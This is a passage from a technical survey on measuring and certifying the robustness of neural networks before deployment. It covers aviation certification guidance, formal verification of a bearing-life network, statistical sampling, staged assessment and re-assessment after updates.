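The usual reply is that nobody certifies a system from test mileage alone. NASA (2024) lists several kinds of evidence as necessary for assuring machine-learned components in aircraft. *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023), a presentation from the supplier Collins Aerospace, recommends combining formal verification with monitors that detect unfamiliar inputs and, for simple systems, very dense testing.

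Combining failure-free operation with other evidence can support a much stronger claim than operation alone. Suppose that proofs, design reviews and laboratory tests give an assessor 90% confidence that a system has no dangerous fault, and that a faulty system would fail once every 10,000 hours on average. After 50,000 hours without a failure, the probability of a fault drops from 10% to about 0.075%, and the expected failure rate is 7.5 × 10^(−8) per hour. Without the other evidence, the assessor could show only that the rate is at most 6 × 10^(−5) per hour, with 95% confidence.

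However, the result depends on how often the assessor expects a faulty system to fail. If a faulty system fails only once every 50,000 hours, the expected rate after the same test is 7.9 × 10^(−7), about ten times as high. The initial 90% is even harder to justify, since no experiment measures it directly. Combining evidence is the only practical approach for very low failure rates, but it replaces part of the missing test mileage with expert judgement.

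Engineers can also reduce how much depends on the network. Cofer describes an aircraft collision-avoidance system in which monitoring software predicts where the network's planned route would lead and switches to a backup planner if that route is unsafe. The team tested this system with a deliberately defective network. The assessor of such a system has to show that the monitor and the backup work, which is easier if both are conventional software.

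### Aviation rules

In a paper for Asia-Pacific regulators, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) says applicants must show that a model performs at an appropriate level and satisfies generalisation and robustness properties. The amount of evidence should be proportionate to the safety risk and to how much people rely on the system. A tool may need no qualification if someone fully and independently checks its outputs. The paper gives no numerical threshold for robustness.

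EASA's most developed guidance is its AI Concept Paper. Issue 02, from March 2024, covers systems that assist people or cooperate with them. EASA released Proposed Issue 03 in June 2026 and accepted comments until 12 August. The proposed issue extends the guidance to reinforcement learning and to advanced automation, in which the human user may be absent during operation.

Binding rules are at an earlier stage. In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness in response to the AI Act. It planned a second proposal for 2026, according to AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025). The industry's own certification standard, ED-324/ARP6983, was still in development when Dmitrii Kirov of Collins Aerospace gave a 2026 conference talk, *Assurance of Machine Learning in Aviation*.

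Machine learning researchers usually use "robustness" to mean how a network responds to small changes around its training data. In Cofer's account, the draft aviation industry standard calls this "stability" and uses "robustness" for how the network responds near the limits of its operational design domain, the range of conditions for which engineers designed it. A proof for small pixel changes would therefore support a claim of stability but might not help meet the robustness requirement.

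### The EASA and Collins Aerospace project

EASA and Collins Aerospace examined what formal methods can contribute to certification in a joint project called ForMuLA, and published their report in April 2023. According to EASA, the test case was a network that estimates the remaining useful life of mechanical bearings in airborne equipment. Ground crews use the estimate to plan maintenance, so a wrong answer does not immediately affect the aircraft's flight.

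The network outputs a number instead of a class, so the margin used for classifiers does not apply. An engineer can instead require stability. If f(x) is the estimated life and e the largest acceptable change in it, the requirement is

|f(x′) − f(x)| ≤ e for every x′ in S(x)

The project also checked monotonicity, meaning that the output moves in the expected direction. For example, the estimated life should not increase when measurements shift towards greater wear. Collins contributed three networks of this kind to VNN-COMP. Ladner and colleagues report that the monotonicity problems use shifts of 5% to 20% from a given point. The networks contain only convolutional and fully connected layers with ReLUs, which most verifiers handle well.

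The running example shows why such a property can be hard to prove. Here m stands for the remaining life and x for wear. Each ReLU has a slope of 0 or 1, and the slope of m is the second ReLU's slope minus the first's. A verifier that treats these slopes as independent gets a range from −1 to 1, so it cannot rule out that estimated life increases with wear. But the second ReLU is active only when the first is, so the true slope is always −1 or 0 and the network is monotonic. It is also stable, since a change of 0.1 in x changes the output by at most 0.1.

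Kirov, Rollini and colleagues (2023), in *Formal Verification of a Neural Network Based Prognostics System for Aircraft Equipment*, describe Collins's method for the bearing problem:

1. They wrote the requirements, such as stability and monotonicity, as mathematical properties that should hold for every input.
2. They replaced each of these with a set of local properties, one around each point in the test data.
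3. They encoded the local properties as linear constraints, so that an existing verification tool could handle them.
4. They combined abstract interpretation, which propagates regions through the network as interval bounds do, with simulations that search for violations.

Cases that neither method settles stay undecided. The numerical results confirmed that the approach is workable for this network.

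The second step limits what we can conclude from the proofs. If a network has 20 inputs and each local proof covers 10% of every input's range, one proof covers 10^(−20) of the whole input space, and 1,000 proofs cover at most 10^(−17). Real measurements occupy only a small part of that space, so the proofs may cover a far larger share of the inputs the network receives in use. How much larger is unknown, and Kirov and colleagues left the empirical evidence for this step and the bounds on its error to future work.

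A network can also be stable and monotonic without being accurate. For example, a network that always predicts 500 hours of remaining life satisfies both properties but is useless for maintenance. The project therefore needed other evidence, including statistical checks of data quality.

EASA concluded that formal methods can help assess stability, robustness and intended behaviour for some key certification objectives, but that the tools need further development to handle high-dimensional models. The ForMuLA report recommends no particular tool. Its results were used in MLEAP, a two-year EASA research project. EASA reports that MLEAP selected three further test cases: speech recognition for air traffic control, drone collision avoidance and visual maintenance inspection.

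Cofer reasonably argues that networks with a few well-defined sensor inputs could qualify for early certification, even for the most critical functions, if engineers can justify the claim that the networks have no unintended behaviour. For low-criticality functions, ordinary testing against requirements may be nearly enough. Large vision networks will not yet meet the objectives for critical functions. Conventional software testing helps little, because it measures how much of the program the tests have run, and that figure reaches 100% too easily on a neural network.

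Other aircraft studies show the value of checking specific behaviour. Cofer reports that engineers used the verifier Marabou on a Boeing collision-avoidance network. They found that the aircraft always turned away from an intruder flying in the same direction less than 2,750 metres away, but did not turn away from an oncoming intruder at the minimum distance. A general robustness score might not have revealed this defect, because the network can give the same wrong instruction throughout the perturbation set.

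A network that violates a property for some inputs may still satisfy it for almost all of them. *Certification of avionic software based on machine learning* (Ducoffe, Gabreau and colleagues, 2024) studies a network that estimates an aircraft's braking distance. The paper's method computes lower and upper bounds on the volume of the input space where monotonicity fails, and the engineer can tighten the bounds with more computation. These bounds give a certifier more information than a report that the property fails, but the volume equals a failure probability only if all inputs are equally likely.

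### The Confiance.ai assessment process

Confiance.ai, a French research programme with industrial partners, has produced a more general procedure. Awadid and Robert describe its version for tests with perturbed data. The starting point is a requirement that states the largest acceptable change in the model's behaviour at a given perturbation intensity. An engineer then proceeds as follows:

1. Collect the information needed for the test, including the task, the type of data and the type of perturbation, such as a change in brightness.
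2. Select a suitable tool from the programme's collection.
3. Apply the perturbation to the test data and measure the model's performance.
4. Compare the result with the performance on unaltered data.
5. Accept the model if the difference is within the limit. If it is slightly above, reduce the perturbation until the model passes. If it is far above, stop and report the result.

The tools cover both deliberate attacks and ordinary faults. One runs PGD and two other attacks. Another, AIMOS, simulates camera vibration with motion blur and sensor failure with missing pixels, columns or lines. Others apply noise to time series or measure how accuracy falls as a corruption becomes more severe.

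The procedure is easy to follow, and engineers outside machine learning can take part. Its main weakness is that it lets testers reduce the perturbation after a narrow failure. If the original intensity came from measurements of the real sensor, passing at a lower intensity doesn't meet the requirement. Awadid and Robert also suggest continuing to reduce the perturbation towards zero, whatever the limit. This shows the full range in which the model works and is more informative than a single pass.

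The published steps also have the engineer compare the measured difference with the limit without accounting for sampling error. Suppose the limit is a loss of two percentage points. On 1,000 images, accuracy falls from 95% to 93.2%, because 30 correct predictions become wrong and 12 wrong ones become correct. The measured loss of 1.8 points passes, but its upper 95% confidence bound is about 2.9 points. With the same proportions, the engineer would need about 28,000 images to show that the loss is below two points.

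The programme tried the procedure on weld inspection, demand forecasting and visual quality control. Feedback from the companies led to improvements in AIMOS. The detailed results are confidential, so outsiders cannot check which limits the companies chose or how often models that passed later failed in use.

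## What should a practical metric provide before deployment?

A robustness metric is useful before deployment if its value can change the decision to deploy. An assessor can test any proposed metric against ten requirements, suggested by the mistakes that published figures have caused or could easily cause.

### The requirements

1. The metric measures a defined quantity. The same ResNet-18 scored 0.0% under attack and about 92.6% under random noise. A definition therefore has to fix the perturbation set, what counts as an error, and whether misclassified images count. Two engineers who have only the definition should get the same figure, apart from sampling error.

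2. The direction of its error is known. An attack score can overstate robust accuracy but not understate it, and certified accuracy does the reverse. CLEVER can err either way by an unknown amount, so its score justifies neither acceptance nor rejection. The test is to ask whether a correctly executed run can report too much robustness, too little, or both. If both, the metric needs an error level.

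3. It comes with a stated uncertainty, which covers the random draws and the choice of test images. Without one, a buyer may prefer a network that leads by five images out of 10,000. Assessors can check the stated intervals on a network whose failure rate they know, such as the running example with p = 27.5%. Over many repetitions, about 95% of the 95% intervals should contain that rate.

4. It does not depend on any one attack. The k-winners-take-all network kept 79.28% accuracy under FAB and 7.40% under a better choice of attacks. A simple check is to add an attack that works differently and see whether the networks change places.

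5. It allows a fair comparison across settings. Mu and Lim point out that this is difficult when developers use different values of κ. Verifier time limits cause the same problem. A developer should not be able to improve the score by changing a setting while the network stays the same.

6. The perturbations are relevant. A proof for pixel changes of up to 8/255 does not cover fog, or even mild scanner noise. Engineers can test this by recording the same scene with and without the disturbance and counting how many of the disturbed images lie inside the perturbation set.

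7. The worst inputs remain visible. The metric, or the results published with it, should show whether failures are spread over all inputs or concentrated on a few. The distribution of the critical ε from Bosman and colleagues is one way to do this for worst-case results.

8. The cost is predictable and grows slowly with the size of the network. After the first 100 inputs, an assessor should be able to estimate the total to within a factor of two or so. A time limit caps what a verifier can cost, but not even the 100 inputs show reliably how many of the hard cases it will settle.

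9. The result is valid for the deployed software. One sabotaged network was 98.11% accurate with ten images at a time and 0.11% accurate with one. At a minimum, the assessor should run a sample of the test images on the deployed hardware, with its real libraries and batch size, and compare the outputs. This can reveal a mismatch but cannot rule one out.

10. The metric has a link to a decision threshold. Before the assessment starts, the assessor should write down which values would lead to approval and which to rejection. If every possible value leads to the same decision, there is no reason to compute the metric.

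### How the methods compare

The table assumes correct software and a sensible choice of perturbations.

| Requirement | Attacks | Fast proofs | Exact proofs | Sampling | Splitting | Model-wide scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defined quantity | Only with the attack named | Only with the verifier named | Yes, if all runs finish | Yes, for a given distribution | Yes, for a given distribution | Definitions vary |
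| Direction of error | Too robust | Too fragile | None, if all runs finish | Either, with error level α | Either; too robust if it misses a region | Same as the method used for each input |
| Stated uncertainty | No | Undecided share | Share of timeouts | Yes | Only if the random steps spread the samples well | Often omits the choice of images |
| Independent of any one attack | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Depends on the method |
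| Fair comparison | Poor if a defence disturbs gradients | Favours networks trained for loose bounds | Same ε and time limit needed | Same distribution, κ and α needed | Same distribution and settings needed | Same treatment of misclassified images needed |
| Relevant perturbations | Any that software can search | Needs a formula with usable bounds | Needs a formula, preferably with few parameters | Any that software can generate | Any that software can change in small steps | Depends on the method |
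| Worst inputs visible | Lists failures | Lists undecided inputs | Lists failures | Gives a rate per input | Gives a rate per input | Averages hide them |
| Cost | Moderate, predictable | Low, mostly predictable | High, unpredictable | Predictable, grows with 1/κ | Low for rare failures, but the number of steps needed is unknown | From one pass per image to years |
| Deployed software | Yes, if run on it | Needs rounding limits | Needs rounding limits | Yes, if run on it | Yes, if run on it | Depends on the method |
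| Decision | Can only reject | Can only approve | Either | Either, unless p is close to κ | Either, if its assumptions hold | Either, if the threshold uses the same score |

Attacks and fast proofs complement each other, since an attack can only show that a network misses a worst-case target and a fast proof can only show that it meets one, however long either runs. Sampling does well in most rows, but it estimates how often the network fails under an assumed input distribution, not how it performs in the worst case, and the estimate is only as good as that assumption.

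### Requirements that conflict

No practical number of queries to a sealed network can prove worst-case robustness by itself, because another network could give the same answers and fail at a point between those queried. The assessor also needs a fact such as a limit on how fast the margin can change. In the running example, the margin changes by at most 1 per unit of x, so a margin of 0.6 at x = −0.45 rules out errors within 0.6 of that point. With c = 0.6, queries at −0.45, 0.37, 0.69, 0.88 and 0.97 cover the whole interval and prove the network robust.

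This does not work for images, because covering a perturbation set with hundreds of dimensions takes far too many queries, and a reliable limit on the rate of change has to come from the weights. If a supplier refuses to give the buyer the weights, an independent laboratory could run the verifier under a confidentiality agreement. Otherwise the buyer has to settle for attacks and sampling.

Comparing networks fairly can conflict with testing each one as strongly as possible. A standard attack makes a comparison easy to repeat, but adaptive attacks can find failures that it misses. If evaluators design adaptive attacks for only some networks, they test those more severely than the rest. Assessors can publish both the standard result and the result from the strongest known attack, and use the lower one for a decision about safety. In their survey, Wang and colleagues call for standard certification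 procedures and recognised benchmarks, which would settle how to produce the standard result.

Robustness is harder to prove against realistic changes to an image. Verifiers work best on small pixel changes or movements that a few parameters can describe, but nobody has an exact formula for real fog. It makes sense to prove robustness to changes that have a formula and measure robustness to other changes on real images.

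Buyers also want a single number for ranking networks, which hides how they perform on the worst inputs. Setting several minimum requirements avoids this. A car maker could require at least 92% accuracy, at least 45% robust accuracy and a failure rate of at most 0.01% for every stop sign in the test set. A network must meet all three requirements, so doing well on one cannot make up for missing another.

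### A staged assessment

Since the methods have different strengths, an assessor can use each one on the inputs that methods needing less computation could not decide. In a hypothetical example, a buyer requires a network to have a robust accuracy of at least 45% on 10,000 test images.

| Stage | Images tested | Result | Range for robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered images | 10,000 | 600 misclassified | 0% to 94% |
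| Attacks | 9,400 | 4,000 broken | 0% to 54% |
| Fast proofs | 5,400 | 3,000 proven robust | 30% to 54% |
| Exact proofs | 2,400 | 1,000 proven robust, 400 refuted | 40% to 50% |

The range is exact for these 10,000 images if the verifiers are sound. For all the inputs the images represent, sampling error widens it to about 39% to 51% at 95% confidence.

How much analysis the assessor needs depends on the buyer's robustness threshold. If the threshold were 60%, the assessor could have rejected the network after the attacks. If it were 25%, the fast proofs would have been enough to approve it. At 45%, the assessor can't yet decide, so there is a reason to analyze the remaining 1,000 images further.

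Giving the verifier more time may not help much. Suppose the limit is five minutes per image and the 1,400 settled images took one minute each on average. The settled images then took about 23 hours in total, and the 1,000 timeouts took 83 hours. Doubling the limit could add another 83 hours, and nobody knows in advance how many more images the verifier would settle.

Changing the order of the stages can also save computation. AutoAttack makes at least 37 million forward passes on the 5,400 surviving images. If interval bounds or a similarly fast method can prove the 3,000 images robust, running it before the attacks saves about 21 million of these passes. The final range stays the same, because no image can be both broken and proven robust.

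### Sampling what remains

For the 1,000 unresolved images, the assessor can at least test whether failures are rare. At κ = 0.01% and α = 5%, the zero-failure rule needs 29,956 draws per image, or about 30 million forward passes in total. At 7 milliseconds each, they take about 58 hours.

With α = 5% for each image, up to 50 of the 1,000 could pass wrongly on average. If the assessor wants at most a 5% chance of even one wrong pass, each test needs α = 0.005%. The number of draws then rises to about 99,000 per image, or 99 million in total.

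Suppose the assessor uses α = 5%, and that 980 images pass while 20 fail at least once. Every failure is an adversarial example, as long as the draws come from the same perturbation set that the proofs cover. The 20 images are then not worst-case robust, which lowers the upper limit from 50% to 49.8%. The 980 passes do not change the lower limit, since an image can fail at a point that random draws practically never hit.

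A report can keep the different kinds of evidence apart by listing them separately:

| Finding | Share of images | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong without any change | 6% | Direct test |
| Wrong for a known change | 44.2% | A stored counterexample for each image |
| Correct for every permitted change | 40% | Proof, assuming exact arithmetic |
| Robustness unresolved, failures rare | 9.8% | No failure in 29,956 uniform draws; failure rate at most 0.01%, with α = 5% per image |

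The report should also name the perturbation set, the attacks, the verifier and its time limit, and the software each stage ran on. Adding the last two rows and calling the network "49.8% robust" would be wrong, because the sum treats a proof and a statistical test as the same guarantee. It is also not yet known whether the network reaches the 45% the buyer asked about, and a cautious buyer would treat that uncertainty as a failure to show compliance.

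Mu and Lim argue that proofs and statistical results need not be kept separate. They propose statistically testing the images whose robustness has not been proved, then combining both results in one lower bound on tower robustness. The mathematics is sound, but tower robustness describes only random noise, so the combined figure omits the proofs' worst-case information.

This approach also takes a lot of computation to measure robustness to random noise. The 4,420 images with a known counterexample may still be correct under nearly all random noise, so they must be sampled too. Testing all 6,000 unproven images at κ = 0.01% takes up to 180 million forward passes. One random draw for each of the 10,000 images estimates tower robustness to within 1.4 points.

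### Choosing between many networks

A developer often has dozens of candidate networks and needs a full assessment of only the best one. König, Hoos and van Rijn (2024), in *Accelerating Adversarially Robust Model Selection for Deep Neural Networks via Racing*, save computation by dropping weak networks early. Their method verifies each candidate on one image, keeps only those with the most robustness proofs so far, and repeats this with the remaining candidates until it has used all the images.

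If the images are in random order, this can drop the best network by accident. A network that is robust on 95% of images still has a 5% chance of failing on the first one, and it is then eliminated if any rival passes. The method therefore starts with each network's most difficult images. It ranks images by the difference between the network's two highest output scores, which equals the margin when the prediction is correct. *Automated machine learning for neural network verification* (König, 2025) confirms that images with an adversarial example tend to have smaller differences.

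The experiment in the thesis used 100 test images, a one-hour limit per run and two sets of networks.

| Networks | Full verification | Reduction in running time | Approximate time left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 for MNIST, ε = 0.04 | 1,380 CPU hours | 108-fold | 13 hours |
| 27 for CIFAR-10, ε = 0.008 | 558 GPU hours | 42-fold | 13 hours |

In both cases the method chose a network with the highest certified accuracy. Part of the saving came from easy decisions, since 12 of the MNIST networks and 15 of the CIFAR-10 networks were not proven robust on any image. As published, the algorithm verifies the winner on all 100 images, so it can reduce the number of MNIST runs by a factor of at most 31. The 108-fold saving therefore means that the remaining runs were also at least three times as fast as the average.

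The method counts a timeout as a lack of robustness. A network that is hard to verify can therefore rank below a less robust one that is easier to verify. This is acceptable for a buyer who needs proofs, but not for one who wants the network with the fewest real failures.

*Approach to Finding a Robust Deep Learning Model* (2025) uses a similar idea when each measurement is a new training run. It assumes that a few measurements can expose a non-robust design, but that confirming a robust one takes many. An exhaustive search would have required training each of 6,912 designs 50 times, for a total of 345,600 networks. The paper's elimination algorithm selected a design after 12 rounds.

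The same asymmetry holds for perturbations. If an image fails on 10% of random draws, finding the first failure takes ten draws on average, whereas certifying an image at κ = 0.01% takes almost 30,000. Rejecting failing images early is therefore the easiest way to save draws.

### The TRASH score

Meyers (2025), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, proposes rejecting networks that take less time to break than to train. His training rate and survival heuristic (TRASH) is

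TRASH = training time per image / expected time until an attack on an image succeeds

A score above 1 counts against the network. Meyers estimates the expected time using survival analysis, a branch of statistics that engineers use to predict when components will fail. His model starts with a standard curve for the probability that an image is still unbroken after time t. It then stretches or compresses this curve according to the attack, the defence, the number of layers and other settings.

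Meyers tested ResNets of five sizes on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with six attacks, four defences and 100 images per attack. Deeper networks survived somewhat longer, but mainly because each prediction took more time. The results are hard to use for a decision because one passage says that every ResNet met the minimum requirement, while the conclusion says that all of them failed it. The experiments also measured training and attack times but did not measure the assessment time that early rejection would save.

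A more basic problem is that the score can be the same whether an attack always succeeds or always fails. Training for 50 epochs (passes through the training data) takes about 50 forward and backward passes per image, and a ten-step attack takes about ten, so the score is about 5 if the attack always succeeds. The formula caps the expected time at the longest time in the data. If the assessor runs only this attack, a network that withstands it on every image therefore also scores about 5, and the assessor would reject it. The score can also improve simply because the developer trains for fewer epochs.

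TRASH may be useful for studying an attacker's costs, but it does not give a failure rate or a bound on robust accuracy. Attacking a random sample of images is a better basis for early rejection. If the network classifies 54 of 100 images correctly both before and after the attack, the upper 95% confidence limit on robust accuracy is about 63%. A buyer who requires 70% robust accuracy can reject the network after testing 1% of the images.

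### Getting more from the same budget

König, van Rijn and Hoos reduce the time each exact proof takes, rather than the number of proofs. Mixed-integer solvers have many settings that affect how they search, so the researchers built a portfolio of configurations tuned for verifying neural networks. This cut average CPU time by factors of up to 4.7 for the verifier MIPVerify and 10.3 for the verifier Venus. The speedup doesn't weaken the guarantee, because the settings change how the solver searches but not the property being verified.

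Trying different attack settings can be more useful than running attacks for longer. In an experiment on support vector machines, an older type of classifier, Meyers found that the errors an attack caused had a correlation of 0.18 with its running time and 0.54 with its step size. Neural networks may behave differently, but an assessor could reasonably try several step sizes on a few hundred images before running more steps on all the images.

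### Re-assessment after an update

Developers may change a network many times after its release, and repeating the whole assessment each time may be impractical. How much of the earlier evidence remains valid depends on what changed.

| Change | Evidence that remains valid | Work to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Different mix of operating conditions | Results for each condition | The weighting, and tests of any new condition |
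| New camera or scanner | Results for the old device only | The choice of perturbations, and tests on images from the new device |
| New processor, library or batch size | Proofs for exact arithmetic | Tests on the deployed system, and any proof that covers rounding |
| New weights | None of the old results directly | Attacks, proofs and sampling |

Old counterexamples are still useful as tests after the weights change. In the staged example, rerunning all 4,420 takes one forward pass each, and any that still causes an error shows that the new network is not robust on that image. Meyers found that support vector machines remained vulnerable to old attacks even after 20 rounds of retraining on adversarial examples. Passing the old tests proves little, however, because an error may have moved only slightly. According to Mu and Lim, a fixed set of adversarial images allows quick, consistent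 comparisons but invites overfitting.

An assessor can sometimes reuse an old proof after a small update to the network. If the update changes every class score by at most δ throughout the perturbation set, the margin changes by at most 2δ, so any image whose old lower bound B exceeds 2δ is still robust. In the running example, lowering c from 0.6 to 0.55 reduces the margin by 0.05 everywhere, so the old bound of 0.1 becomes 0.05 and the network remains robust. The assessor has to store B as well as the verdict. Verifiers usually stop as soon as B is positive, so the assessor would have to ask for a larger bound in advance. A reliable value for δ also requires a proof, which is realistic for minor changes such as slight rounding of the weights but rarely for full retraining.

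Meyers argues that collecting and labelling new test data for every change would be too expensive. He suggests fitting a survival model to many training runs and using it to predict how a change in settings affects the time until an attack succeeds. He uses 1,000 trials for each combination of dataset and hardware. Engineers can use these predictions to decide what to train next, but they are based on settings and measured times, so they cannot replace tests of the final weights.

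Comparing the old and new networks on the same inputs reduces the labelling. Let d be the probability that they give different predictions on a random input from use. The new network can be wrong only where the old one was wrong or where the two disagree, so

p_new ≤ p_old + d

Here p_old and p_new are the overall failure rates in use. If the networks agree on all of 29,956 random inputs, then d is at most 0.01% with 95% confidence, and nobody has to label the inputs. After retraining, the networks will usually disagree on some inputs. If they disagree on 200 out of 10,000, people need to label only those 200 to estimate whether the failure rate rose or fell.

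Repeated updates also give a bad network more chances to pass. Suppose a developer submits 20 versions that all slightly exceed the tolerance, and the assessor tests each with new draws at α = 5%. The chance that at least one passes is 64%. To prevent this, the assessor can give the k-th version an error level of α/(k(k + 1)), the same division Voráček uses for repeated looks at one sample. At κ = 0.01%, the tenth version then needs about 77,000 draws per image without a failure, compared with 29,956 for a single test.
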